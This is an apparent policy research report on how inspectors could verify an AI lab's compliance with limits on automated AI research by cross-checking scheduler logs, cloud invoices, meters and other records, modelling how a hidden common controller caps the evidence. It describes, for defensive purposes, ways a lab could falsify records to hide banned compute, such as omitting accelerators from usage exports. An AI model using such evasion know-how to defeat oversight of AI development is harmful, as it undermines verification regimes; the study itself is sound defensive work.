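# When Separate Records Share a Controller: Testing the Independence of Sources in AI Lab Inspections

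## Why inspectors compare a lab's records, and what the comparison assumes

Cross-checking means comparing records from different sources to find out whether someone's account of events is true. Financial auditors do this when they match a company's books against its bank statements. Inspectors could use the same method on an AI laboratory that has agreed to limit research in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The lab would declare what it had done with its computers, and the inspectors would compare that declaration with records held by the lab, the company that rents it computing power, its electricity supplier and others. Agreement among these records is strong evidence that the declaration is true if no single party could have altered them all, and much weaker evidence if one party could have.

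### What an agreement would forbid

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems, from writing the code for an experiment to judging its results. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI policy institute GovAI. The fear is that each generation of systems will build a stronger one faster than anybody can check it, a process known as recursive self-improvement. AI Safety Connect and two other civil-society groups urged governments to limit it in their *Statement on RSI 2026*, issued in September 2026 during the UN General Assembly.

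An international agreement of this kind is still a proposal. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could verify one, starting from a draft treaty that he and colleagues wrote in 2025. The draft would restrict research as well as AI chips, because AI progress also depends on data and algorithms, which could keep improving under a cap on computing power alone. It would ban some sensitive research and allow the rest under monitoring. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would have to stop research that advances frontier capabilities but could keep serving its existing models to customers.

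The line between permitted and forbidden work is unsettled. Scher deliberately leaves it open, and Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement at all. Wherever the line is drawn, one company will do both kinds of work on the same machines, which makes an inspector's job harder.

### Why records as well as machines

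Those machines are accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic of AI. An inspector who walks through a data centre sees only what they are doing that day. An accelerator that ran a banned experiment last month and is now used to answer customers' questions looks no different. Records cover past use, and ordinary business produces many of them anyway.

Research can also be done with little hardware. Scher cites an estimate by Peter Barnett that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common Nvidia accelerator, and regards clusters of that size as effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large one, so a lab has to use far more chips to find out whether an idea is worth using. Trials at that scale leave traces in several organisations'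 files, and cross-checking can help inspectors find them.

One of the mechanisms Scher lists is recordkeeping, in which a lab would keep an auditable record of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and hand over parts of it on request. He thinks this would be easier to accept than permanent auditors inside the company, but would provide weaker evidence. He ranks it tenth of twelve in a group ordered by priority. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states declare relevant activities and open facility records to inspectors.

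### The record sources and who keeps them

A *record source* is a system or organisation that keeps records an inspector can consult. Its *record keeper* is the person or organisation that holds those records and is responsible for them. Five kinds of record source matter most here.

The job scheduler is the software that queues computing jobs and assigns them to machines. The lab keeps its log, which normally shows who submitted each job, which accelerators it occupied, and when it started and stopped. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a fuller version, in which a company database would cover every hour of accelerator use and list the owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets of each research job. The company would publish totals from the database, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

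A lab that rents its machines also receives a cloud invoice, which lists the type and quantity of computing capacity the provider charged for. The provider keeps the billing records and the lab holds a copy. Both have a commercial reason to want the invoice to be accurate, at least when they deal at arm's length.

Electricity metering is cruder but harder to avoid, because thousands of accelerators at work draw megawatts. The utility normally owns the meter where the supply enters a site and keeps the readings. Data centres often also have meters for individual rooms or racks, but these belong to whoever runs the building.

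Door badges and staff rotas show who was on site and who was on call. The employer usually keeps these records, sometimes with help from a landlord or security contractor. They become less useful as research becomes more automated. Scher points out that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI systems are good enough at it. A project run by software agents might not appear in a rota.

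Support data comes from the chip maker. When it provides replacement parts and software updates for accelerators, the maker may learn their serial numbers, installation dates, error logs and some indication of how heavily they have been used. How much it learns depends on the contract and on what the customer allows the machines to transmit. The maker keeps the data, often in a different country from the lab.

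A meter records kilowatt-hours and an invoice records hours of rental, but neither shows what the work was for. If a lab ran a forbidden experiment and logged it as customer service, its invoice and meter readings would be accurate and would still agree with the false declaration. Dean and Larsen count such misclassification among the attacks that worry them most, along with the use of computing power outside the company's own accounts. So the comparison works best against lies about quantity, such as denying that machines were running at all.

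### What cross-checking assumes

The method assumes that a forger has to falsify each source separately. Deleting a job from the scheduler's log requires an administrator's password. Changing a utility's readings requires help from someone at the utility or a break-in to its systems, and changing the chip maker's files requires another separate operation. Each operation takes effort and adds a chance that the forger gets a date wrong or that an accomplice refuses or talks. Under this assumption, every additional source that matches the declaration gives it *corroboration*, the support a claim gains when a second source agrees with the first.

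Suppose instead that the administrator who can edit the scheduler's log can also edit the data behind the invoice. The two documents still come from different organisations and still agree, but the second adds little evidence, because someone who falsified one could also falsify the other. The records may look identical whether or not one person can edit both. The rest of this report examines when the assumption of independence holds and how an inspector could find out.

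### What current proposals say about combining sources

Proposals for verifying AI agreements already combine several kinds of evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures from eight proposals into common categories, and a single proposal can contain as many as a hundred measures. The proposal that relies most on combining evidence is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). They describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, a description this report examines later. One layer uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached from outside: taps on the network between chips, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and together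 they would compensate for one another's failures.

Most of what Baker and colleagues propose differs considerably from the five business records above. They want monitoring devices that both sides have vetted and that are physically secured against tampering, whereas the utility's meter and the cloud provider's billing system exist for other reasons and nobody has vetted them for this one. But the special devices are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined party could evade the on-chip and off-chip layers until there is substantial progress in research and infrastructure, and that only the layers built on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. Their methods also target a larger scale, thousands of chips over several months. An inspectorate that began work soon would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary records.

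Scher's broader catalogue has 28 mechanisms in four groups: eight for finding covert projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how declared chips are used and three for keeping dangerous knowledge and models from spreading. He marks five of the 28 as not being verification in the usual sense. He touches on combining sources in a few places. For instance, inspectors might compare a lab's records with its visible products or require a cryptographically signed ledger of its code. Such a signature makes later tampering evident but does not ensure that the first entry is true. He also considers written attestations from five or more employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is under way, and judges that these would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. The weakness arises because all the signatories have the same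 employer.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which express how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, and AAL-2, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, is their near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, the top level, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues also call for auditors who are free of commercial and political influence, with disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs. These rules protect the auditor's independence but do not make the records independent of one another, so an honest auditor can still reach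 the wrong conclusion if one party has edited all the files.

### What outside assessors depend on today

This gap appears in the most thorough outside assessment of recent months, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

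METR took no payment for this, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic supplied the internal data and the people who explained it. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company could decline individual requests and redact any non-public information. It redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work. That check would have been the most useful part for an inspector working under an agreement.

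None of this suggests that Anthropic falsified anything, and METR had not set out to detect falsification. METR's access was also better than what came before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto its publication, although it redacted nothing. The reviewers had taken on the work before Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR staff now work at Anthropic with company equipment and in company workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can see many more records, but Anthropic keeps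 all of them.

### An invented case: five sources and one false declaration

A hypothetical lab has signed an agreement of the kind Scher describes. It rents accelerators from a cloud provider, and its declaration for one month lists only permitted work, mostly serving existing models to customers. In fact, it also ran a banned research project on 2,000 accelerators for 30 days, or 2,000 × 24 × 30 = 1.44 million accelerator-hours. These accelerators are in a building with its own utility meter. The declaration describes them as newly installed racks not yet in service, which Dean and Larsen's scheme would classify as idle computing power.

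If each accelerator draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the building used about 2 gigawatt-hours that the declaration leaves out. At two dollars an accelerator-hour, the rental would cost about 2.9 million dollars, which could go unnoticed in a big company's accounts. Dean and Larsen argue that robust auditing could hold the error in a lab's reported use of computing power to about 6 percent, even against serious attempts at evasion. For a lab with 100,000 accelerators, these 2,000 are 2 percent, so totals alone would not expose them. The inspectors therefore ask for records about this building and these machines.

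| Source | Record keeper | What the inspectors find |
|---|---|---|
| A. Scheduler records | The lab | No jobs on the 2,000 accelerators |
| B. Cloud invoice | The cloud provider | No charge for them |
| C. Meter readings | The electricity utility | Consumption that fits racks standing idle |
| D. Badge and rota records | The lab's security and personnel offices | No research staff in the building or on call for it |
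| E. Support data | The chip maker, in another country | No sign that the accelerators have entered service |

The inspectors have five sources from four organisations, and all five support a false declaration. Four of the sources are in the *host state*, the state where the lab operates, and the fifth is abroad. A truthful record of what happened in that building would have contradicted the declaration on almost every line of the table.

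## What independence means, and how much a hidden link costs

Statisticians, instrument engineers and fraud investigators each mean something different by "independent", and two of a lab's records can be independent in one sense but not in the other two. Inspectors looking for deception need the fraud investigators' sense, which is also the hardest to check.

### Three meanings of the word

Two records are *statistically independent* when knowing one does not change the odds for the other. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, a set of textbook slides on reliability engineering, defines the failures of two machine parts as independent if one part is equally likely to fail whether or not the other has failed. Good records of the same event should not be independent in this sense. If an invoice and an electricity meter track the same accelerators, a busy month raises both.

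*Independence of errors given the truth* is a narrower idea. Two records err independently if inspectors who already knew what had happened would learn nothing more about one record by reading the other. Engineers want a backup instrument to be independent of the main one in this sense.

*Independence against a forger* holds when no single party can alter both records or order someone else to alter them. It depends on passwords, contracts and legal powers, and nobody can determine it from the numbers.

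The third kind can hold alone. Suppose two unrelated utilities buy the same model of meter and neither tampers with it, but a design fault makes it read low under heavy load. Nobody controls both meters, yet their errors occur together, and their readings rise and fall together. Reliability engineers use the term "coupling factor" for a property that exposes several items to the same cause of failure. Rausand lists shared design, software and maintenance staff among the typical ones.

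Two records can also have independent errors without being statistically independent or separately controlled. A lab's job scheduler sometimes loses an entry when it restarts, and the lab's own power sensors drift in hot weather. These faults are unrelated. But both records follow the workload, so they are not statistically independent, and one administrator may hold the passwords to both.

Records can be statistically independent without being independent in other senses. Suppose a site has two halls whose workloads vary separately, and the disputed fact is the site's total electricity use. One hall's log gives no information about the other's, so the two are statistically independent. But anyone who knew the true total could subtract one hall's figure from it to get the other's, so the logs are not independent given the truth. If one building manager keeps both, they are not independent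 against a forger either.

Baker and colleagues claim that their six layers of verification are "largely independent", which is more plausible for errors than for forgery. The layers use very different mechanisms, so a flaw in a chip's security features need not affect a power sensor. But Baker and colleagues also say that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of a violator's accomplices, and that interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie. A state that picked a small, loyal project team would weaken both layers at once. The network taps and analog sensors would both need trusted computing clusters to analyse their data, and an attacker who compromised a shared cluster could defeat both. The risk would be lower if both sides vetted the clusters, but how independent the six layers are would depend on who ran them.

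### Control that nobody has used yet

Suppose a cloud provider and an electricity utility operate in the same host state. They have different owners and computer systems, and their staff have never discussed a customer's records with each other. However, a security law allows one ministry to secretly order either firm to change what it reports. The ministry has never done so. Both firms report honestly, and their mistakes are unrelated.

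The ministry still has *common control*, meaning that one party can alter two or more record sources or order others to alter them. While the ministry does not use that power, it has *latent control*, which is common control that has left no trace in the records.

Years of ordinary disagreement between the provider's and the utility's records are good evidence that nobody has been copying one from the other. For example, the two firms may close their books on different days, or a broken meter may take a month to replace, so their figures never quite match. This history does little to rule out an unused power to control both records, because the firms would have disagreed just as often with the secret law as without it.

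A history of ordinary mismatches greatly lowers the suspicion of a shared controller only if a controller would probably have interfered during that time. Suppose inspectors start with a 5 percent suspicion that someone controls both firms, and then see 36 months of ordinary mismatches. If a controller would visibly interfere in any given month with 10 percent probability, the chance of 36 quiet months under a controller is 0.9^36, or about 2 percent, and the suspicion falls to about 0.1 percent. If the monthly chance of interference is one in a thousand, the suspicion falls only to 4.8 percent. If the controller is saving its influence for one important lie, the suspicion stays at 5 percent.

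Inspectors should worry most about the last kind of controller. A secret order is most useful when nobody suspects it, so a ministry has a reason not to use one for trivial matters. When the ministry does act, it can change only the lines about the forbidden project and leave the usual mismatches everywhere else.

### The price of a hidden link

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly agreement supports the lab's declaration. It is the probability of the observed agreement if the declaration is true, divided by its probability if the declaration is false. A ratio of 1 means the agreement is no evidence either way, and a ratio of 100 is strong evidence.

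Suppose there are n sources, which always agree when a declaration is true. Let f be the chance that a false declaration passes one separately controlled source, because the forger falsified that source or the source missed the activity. Let c be the chance that one party controls all n sources.

If the declaration is false and nobody controls all the sources, it has to pass each one separately. Provided that success with one does not make success with another more likely, the chance of passing them all is f multiplied by itself n times, or fⁿ. If one party does control them all, assume it makes every record match, so the chance is 1. Weighting the two possibilities gives the probability of agreement under a false declaration:

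c + (1 − c)fⁿ

Under a true declaration the probability of agreement is 1, so the likelihood ratio is:

1 / (c + (1 − c)fⁿ)

Adding sources makes fⁿ smaller but does not change the first c in the denominator, so the ratio can never exceed 1/c. If there is a 5 percent chance that one party controls everything, the ratio cannot exceed 20, however many sources agree.

With f = 0.1, meaning that a lie gets past each separate source one time in ten, the ratios are as follows.

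| Agreeing sources | No common control (c = 0) | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 17 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99 | 19.96 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.9 | 19.996 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 19.9996 |

In a case like the lab with five sources and one false declaration, an inspector who ignores a 5 percent chance of common control would overstate the evidence by a factor of about 5,000. Once the inspector accounts for that chance, a sixth source adds almost nothing, raising the likelihood ratio from 19.996 to 19.9996. Work that cuts the chance to 1 percent raises the ratio to about 100.

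This assumes that the suspected controller can also reach the sixth source. If it cannot, that source must fail to expose the false declaration without the controller's help, even when the other five are controlled. The probability of agreement under a false declaration falls to about 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, and the ratio rises to about 200. One record outside the controller's reach is therefore worth far more than several within it.

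To turn the likelihood ratio into a probability, inspectors need an initial estimate of how likely the declaration is to be true. Suppose they put it at 80 percent before comparing any records, which is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. With c = 0.05, the new odds are 80 to 1, so the declaration is 98.8 percent likely to be true, and about one such declaration in 81 would be false. With c = 0.01, the odds are 400 to 1, and the declaration is 99.75 percent likely to be true. If the inspectors had assumed the records were completely separate, they would have put the chance of a false declaration at about one in 400,000.

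The same arithmetic applies in cryptography. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) examined a standard test of whether a large number is prime. Each round wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most one time in four, so enough rounds should make an error as unlikely as anyone wishes. But a memory fault could make the program accept everything. They put the chance of such a fault at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month of running. More rounds cannot reduce the risk of error below that level, and Gunn and colleagues calculate that the usual analysis understates the risk by a factor of about 2⁸⁰. Their error formula matches the denominator above, with the memory fault in place of the hidden controller.

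### When perfect agreement is suspicious

The formula assumes that records always agree when the declaration is true, but real records contain errors. Suppose each honest source matches a true declaration only nine times in ten, while a controller makes all the records match whether or not the declaration is true. With c = 0.05 and f = 0.1, the likelihood ratio then peaks at about 14.6 with three sources and falls to about 12 with five and about 3 with twenty. At least one of twenty honest records would probably fail to match, so a perfect match makes a controller more likely.

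Gunn and colleagues work through the same effect for police identity parades. They take error rates from experiments in which witnesses picked out the real culprit 52 percent of the time and, by their estimate, an innocent suspect about 13 percent of the time. They then suppose that one parade in a hundred is biased, so that every witness has a 90 percent chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt never reaches 95 percent, however many witnesses agree, and it starts to fall after the third. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

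They also cite a rule of ancient Jewish law that required the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, to acquit a defendant if every judge voted to condemn. The rule makes statistical sense in their model.

The size of the effect depends on how often honest records disagree, which inspectors can learn from sites where nobody has a reason to lie. It also depends on how the controller behaves. A careful controller would leave some disagreements in place, so small ones are only weak evidence that the records are independent. If the records never disagree, inspectors should ask why.

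### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

All this assumes that agreement between separate sources is stronger evidence than repeated agreement from one. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis, which says that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Some philosophers have shown that the thesis does not always hold.

The best-known challenge comes from the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* and later in their book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In their model, a reliable instrument is always right, while an unreliable one gives a favourable report at random with some fixed probability, whatever the truth. Suppose each instrument is reliable with probability 0.2, and an unreliable one gives a favourable report one time in ten. Two favourable reports then have a likelihood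 ratio of about 12 if they come from separate instruments, and 26 if they come from the same one.

The single instrument does better because an unreliable one would seldom give two favourable reports in a row. The repetition is evidence that the instrument works, and if it works, its reports are conclusive. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) had presented the same surprising conclusion in an early preprint.

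Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, restates their result as a condition. Let r be the chance that a source is reliable and α the chance that an unreliable one reports favourably. Two separate sources give stronger support than one repeated source whenever (1 − α)(1 − r) is less than 0.5. In the example it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is above 0.5, so the repeated source gives stronger support.

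A forger who controls a record makes it match the declaration every time, so α is 1 and the left side of Claveau's condition is zero. Separate sources then always give stronger evidence than a shared one. Suppose each source has a 95 percent chance of being honest. Two matching records from one source have a likelihood ratio of 20, and so do two hundred, because 20 is the ceiling 1/c when c = 0.05. Two matching records from separately controlled sources have a ratio of 400.

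Bovens and Hartmann conceded that their result does not cover unreliable instruments whose reports are not random. Claveau thinks such instruments are the normal case in science. For example, running the same flawed calculation twice on the same data gives the same wrong answer. Claveau rebuilt the model with sources that lean consistently one way, and found that fully separate sources always did better than fully shared ones.

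His rescue was incomplete. For sources that share only some of their possible faults, he found cases in which a little more independence weakened the confirmation, though only when the sources were at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent, and that the counterexamples disappear with a better one.

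Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, consider both sources that have different reasons to be wrong and sources that report on different consequences of the hypothesis. They proved that when sources are consistently biased, two fully separate sources always beat one shared source, but testing different consequences does not always help. In one example, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 percent, which rises to 79 percent after a favourable report from a fairly trustworthy source. A second favourable report from that source leaves the probability at 79 percent if it is about the same consequence, but lowers it to 67 percent if it is about a different one.

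The drop happens because each consequence in the example occurs only a third of the time even if the hypothesis is true, so bias becomes the better explanation for two successes in a row. For an inspector, the declaration is the hypothesis, and low meter readings or an invoice with no charge are its consequences. Claveau and Grenier show that the reversal is impossible when a true hypothesis always produces the consequence, as the likelihood-ratio formula assumes. If honest records matched a true declaration only nine times in ten, a reversal would require, among other things, that they match a false declaration less than one time in ten.

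They conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. A later paper, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), questions a premise both sides had shared, that an unreliable source gives no information. In its model, good sources can make random mistakes, and biased sources can favor one answer without always giving it. The model may fit a forger with limited access, who can alter most entries in a record but not all of them.

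For inspections, then, the answer to this dispute depends mainly on how a bad source behaves and how often honest records agree. If bad sources err at random, checking one source again may be more useful than finding another. If someone controls them, checking again is useless. Inspectors have to guard against both, but ordinary testing usually finds random faults. Control is the harder problem, and it is a strong reason to use separate sources.

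### The same ceiling in reliability engineering

Engineers knew the limits of redundancy long before anyone proposed inspecting AI labs. They install several pumps or sensors so that the system still works if one fails, but sometimes a single cause disables them all. They call this a common-cause failure. In one of Rausand's examples, two pressure sensors both miss a dangerous rise because solids have plugged the pipe they share, or because someone calibrated both wrongly.

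The most common way to allow for such failures is the beta-factor model, which divides an item's failure rate into an independent part and a common-cause part. Beta is the common-cause share, which is also the chance that a given failure came from a shared cause. Jones (2024), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation, puts the typical share at about a tenth of all failures. He concludes, in line with the table above, that redundancy cannot push the total failure probability below the common-cause probability, and that adding identical units beyond the second or third usually helps little. His remedies include using different technologies and manufacturers and avoiding shared control, power or location.

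Beta is a share of failures, whereas c is the probability that a controller exists. We can convert one to the other if we count a source as failing whenever a false declaration passes it. With c = 0.05 and f = 0.1, a false declaration passes any one source with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. Common control accounts for 0.05 of that, so beta is about 34 percent. With the same f, a beta of 10 percent corresponds to a c of about 1.1 percent.

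Another limitation of the beta-factor model, which also applies to the inspection formula, is that a shared cause must disable either one item or all of them. Neither can represent a party that controls three sources out of five, so inspectors have to group sources by controller. Some engineers use the more detailed alpha-factor model, which estimates separately how often two, three or more components fail together.

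Rausand also points out that engineers using the beta-factor model often hold the total failure rate fixed, so reducing beta raises the calculated rate of independent failures, which makes no sense. This problem does not arise in the inspection formula, because c and f are separate and reducing one does not change the other.

The biggest difference from pump failures is that a controller can choose when to falsify records. Engineers can estimate from past failures how often a shared cause will make pumps fail. A controller can wait until a lie would be most useful, so a history without lies is a poor guide to what the controller will do later.

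### If nobody can measure c

One objection is that nobody knows c. Latent control by definition leaves no record, and there is no archive of secretly coordinated inspection records that we could use to estimate a rate. A ratio of 20 would therefore look precise but rest on a guess.

Nuclear engineers, who have far better data, face a milder version of this problem. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US database of common-cause failures at nuclear plants gained 164 events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020. Events in which every redundant component failed fell from 25 to 2. The decline is good for safety but makes the probabilities harder to estimate, and Ma and colleagues think a new method may be necessary. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts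 the beta-factor approach to software in digital control systems.

When engineers have little data, they often use a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, the variety of equipment and whether different people maintain it. The answers add up to a score, which a table converts into a beta between 0.5 and 5 percent for logic units and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors. Inspectors could write a similar checklist about passwords, owners and legal powers. The answers would be useful, but any table that converted them into a value of c would be based on judgement, not on a history of failures.

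The objection is correct about the number, but the formula is still useful without an exact value of c because it shows which uncertainty matters. Suppose f could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3. With five sources and no common control, the ratio would range from about 400 to more than 3 million. With c = 0.05, it ranges only from 19 to 20, so inspectors gain little by arguing about how hard it is to falsify one record. Raising c from 0.01 to 0.2 lowers the ratio from about 100 to 5, so they should focus on finding out whether one party could alter all the records.

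An inspector who is unsure about c still can't ignore it. If c is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent, the right value to use is the average, 5 percent, because the probability of agreement is linear in c. That gives a ratio of 20. Averaging the two ratios, 100 and 11, would give about 56 and overstate the evidence.

Inspectors can also work backwards from the decision they have to make. Suppose they start at 80 percent, as before, and need to be 99 percent sure before they accept a declaration. Their odds must rise from 4:1 to 99:1, which takes a ratio of about 25. With five agreeing sources, that requires c to be no more than about 4 percent. Judging whether c is below 4 percent is easier than estimating c, and sometimes the answer will be clear. But if one expert puts c at 0.1 percent and another at 30 percent, the ratio could be nearly 1,000 or barely more than 3. Inspectors should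 then not rely on the agreement to accept the declaration until they have found out why the experts differ.

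## Shared data pipelines, administrators and vendors

Experts might disagree about the chance of common control partly because they look at different stages in a record's history. Although a scheduler log and a cloud invoice come from two companies, both may repeat the same database entry, one engineer may have the passwords to both systems, or one supplier may run the software underneath.

### One job and its copies

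Two records have a *common origin* if someone copied or computed them from the same underlying data. Computing centres produce such records every day for ordinary reasons.

Suppose a lab uses Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on research clusters, to run a team's job on 512 accelerators for ten hours. *Accounting and Resource Limits*, part of the documentation from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, explains that Slurm can record accounting information for every job in a text file or a database. A site with several clusters can send all their records through one intermediate program, which stores them in a single place.

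The job therefore starts as one database entry, from which the lab calculates 512 × 10 = 5,120 accelerator-hours. An overnight export adds up the hours for each team. Internal billing software multiplies them by a price, say two dollars, and charges $10,240 to the team's budget. A dashboard charts the same hours for managers. After a year, the lab moves old entries into archive files. An inspector could then find the same job in five places.

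| Record | Where its figure comes from | Separate measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler database | Slurm's log of which machines the job occupied, and when | Yes |
| Usage export | The scheduler database | No |
| Internal bill | The usage export, multiplied by a price | No |
| Managers' dashboard | The scheduler database or the usage export | No |
| Archive | The scheduler database | No |
| Accelerator telemetry | Activity and temperature counters on the chips | Yes |
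| Rack power readings | Power sensors in the building | Yes |

Agreement among the first five rows shows only that the copying worked. If the entry was false before the export ran, all the later records repeat the falsehood. If a lie again gets past each separate source one time in ten, five separate sources would give a likelihood ratio of 100,000, but a database and four copies of it give only 10, the same as the database alone.

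Missing entries spread in the same way. When Slurm's accounting service stops responding, new records wait in a queue, and SchedMD warns that Slurm starts dropping them if the queue fills. Every export and bill would then omit the same jobs, so they would still agree with one another.

Copies still have some value because each one preserves the database as it was when the copy was made. If someone changes an entry in March, a copy made in February will no longer match it, unless the same person can change the copy too. Dean and Larsen's proposal that companies publish their usage totals every two weeks has this advantage. A company could not quietly revise a published total, although the total could have been false from the start.

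Some features only appear to provide a second record. SchedMD says the backup host for the accounting service should be on a different machine from the main one, but both use the same database, so the backup protects against machine failure without adding evidence. Archive files are a little better, but staff can load them back into the database, so entries that inspectors find there may have come from the archive. Slurm can also write a short completion record for each job to a separate text file. SchedMD calls this probably redundant at sites with full accounting, but an inspector might still want it because a later change to the database would not alter the file.

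A busy accelerator draws far more power than an idle one, so power readings can contradict a log that shows no jobs. But at most labs, staff collect these readings themselves, sometimes on the same servers as the scheduler database, so the readings and the log can still be under common control.

### Whose metering is behind the invoice

A cloud provider's invoice may be based on figures the lab supplied. Suppose a provider rents the lab a dedicated cluster, the lab runs its own scheduler on it, and the contract charges by use. Each month the lab sends a usage export, which the provider turns into an invoice. The lab in the invented case could leave its 2,000 undeclared accelerators out of the export, and the provider would then honestly issue an invoice with no charge for them.

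If the provider uses its own metering, its systems record when each machine was assigned to the lab's account and when it was returned, and the lab cannot write to those systems. An invoice that falsely showed no charge would then require an accomplice at the provider, a break-in or a metering failure. An invoice based on the provider's own metering could look identical to one that isn't, so the inspector has to learn from the contract and the billing staff which kind it is.

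Large customers often sign fixed-price contracts, reserving machines for a year or more and paying the same amount whether the machines are busy or idle. An invoice under such a contract is consistent with any account of how the lab used the machines, so its likelihood ratio on that question is 1. It would still show that the lab was paying for the machines, which might be hard to explain if the lab had declared that they were not yet in service.

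Inspectors also need to know who has controlled a billing file. Amazon's and Google's cloud services let customers export itemised billing data to storage in their own accounts. The figures come from the provider's metering, but once the file arrives, the lab's administrators can change or delete it. Inspectors should therefore get the data directly from the provider. Comparing it with the lab's copy would also be useful, because a difference would suggest that someone had edited that copy.

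### Two databases, one administrator

Every large computer system needs *privileged accounts*, logins that can do things ordinary users cannot, such as read everybody's data, change settings or give other people access. On a Slurm cluster, a site can stop ordinary users from seeing one another's jobs, but according to SchedMD this does not restrict the all-powerful root account, the account Slurm runs under, or designated administrators. An inspector with an ordinary login might therefore see a report that looks complete but omits other users' jobs.

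The power to change records is also concentrated. SchedMD's setup instructions give the accounting software full rights over the database it uses. The password is in a configuration file that only the software's own account should be able to read. This is normal practice, and it lets whoever controls that account change any team's job records. If several clusters report to one accounting service, the account must have the same name and user ID number on all of them, so clusters in separate buildings may have the same administrator.

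Databases with different owners can have the same weakness. Suppose a lab's research department owns the scheduler database, its finance department owns the billing database, and neither can log in to the other's. Each department decides what its database is for and answers for its contents, but the same infrastructure team keeps both running and may control several systems beneath them.

| Shared system | What its administrator can do |
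|---|---|
| Central login service | Give anyone access to either database, or reset the password of somebody who has it |
| Servers or cloud account | Reach the files in which both databases keep their data, whatever permissions the databases themselves enforce |
| Backups | Decide which past versions survive and which one staff restore after a failure |
| Central log store | Decide how long the traces of administrators' own actions last |

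Companies have good reasons to centralise these systems. A central login service, for example, lets them close a departing employee's access everywhere at once. But the same person or team may be able to change both databases even if they have different owners, and an inspector who asks only about ownership could miss this.

In the invented case, the scheduler records and the badge and rota records came from different offices of the lab. If one infrastructure team runs the servers for all of them, the inspectors should treat them as a *linked set*, a group of record sources that one party can alter together, and count them as one source. If the lab runs its scheduler database on rented servers, the cloud provider's staff control those machines and may be able to access both the scheduler records and the invoice. Encryption makes this harder if only the lab has the keys.

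### Separation of duties and its limits

The usual remedy is *separation of duties*, the rule that nobody should be able to complete a sensitive action alone. In an accounts office, the clerk who writes the cheques does not also check them against the bank statement. For a database, one engineer might request a change, a second approve it and a third review a log that the other two cannot edit.

The rule has well-known weak points. Companies keep emergency accounts that skip the approval step so that someone can act quickly when a system fails, and nobody may review their use for weeks. The administrator of the approval software may be able to approve anything. People change jobs and keep their old permissions. When several engineers share a login, the log shows only the account name.

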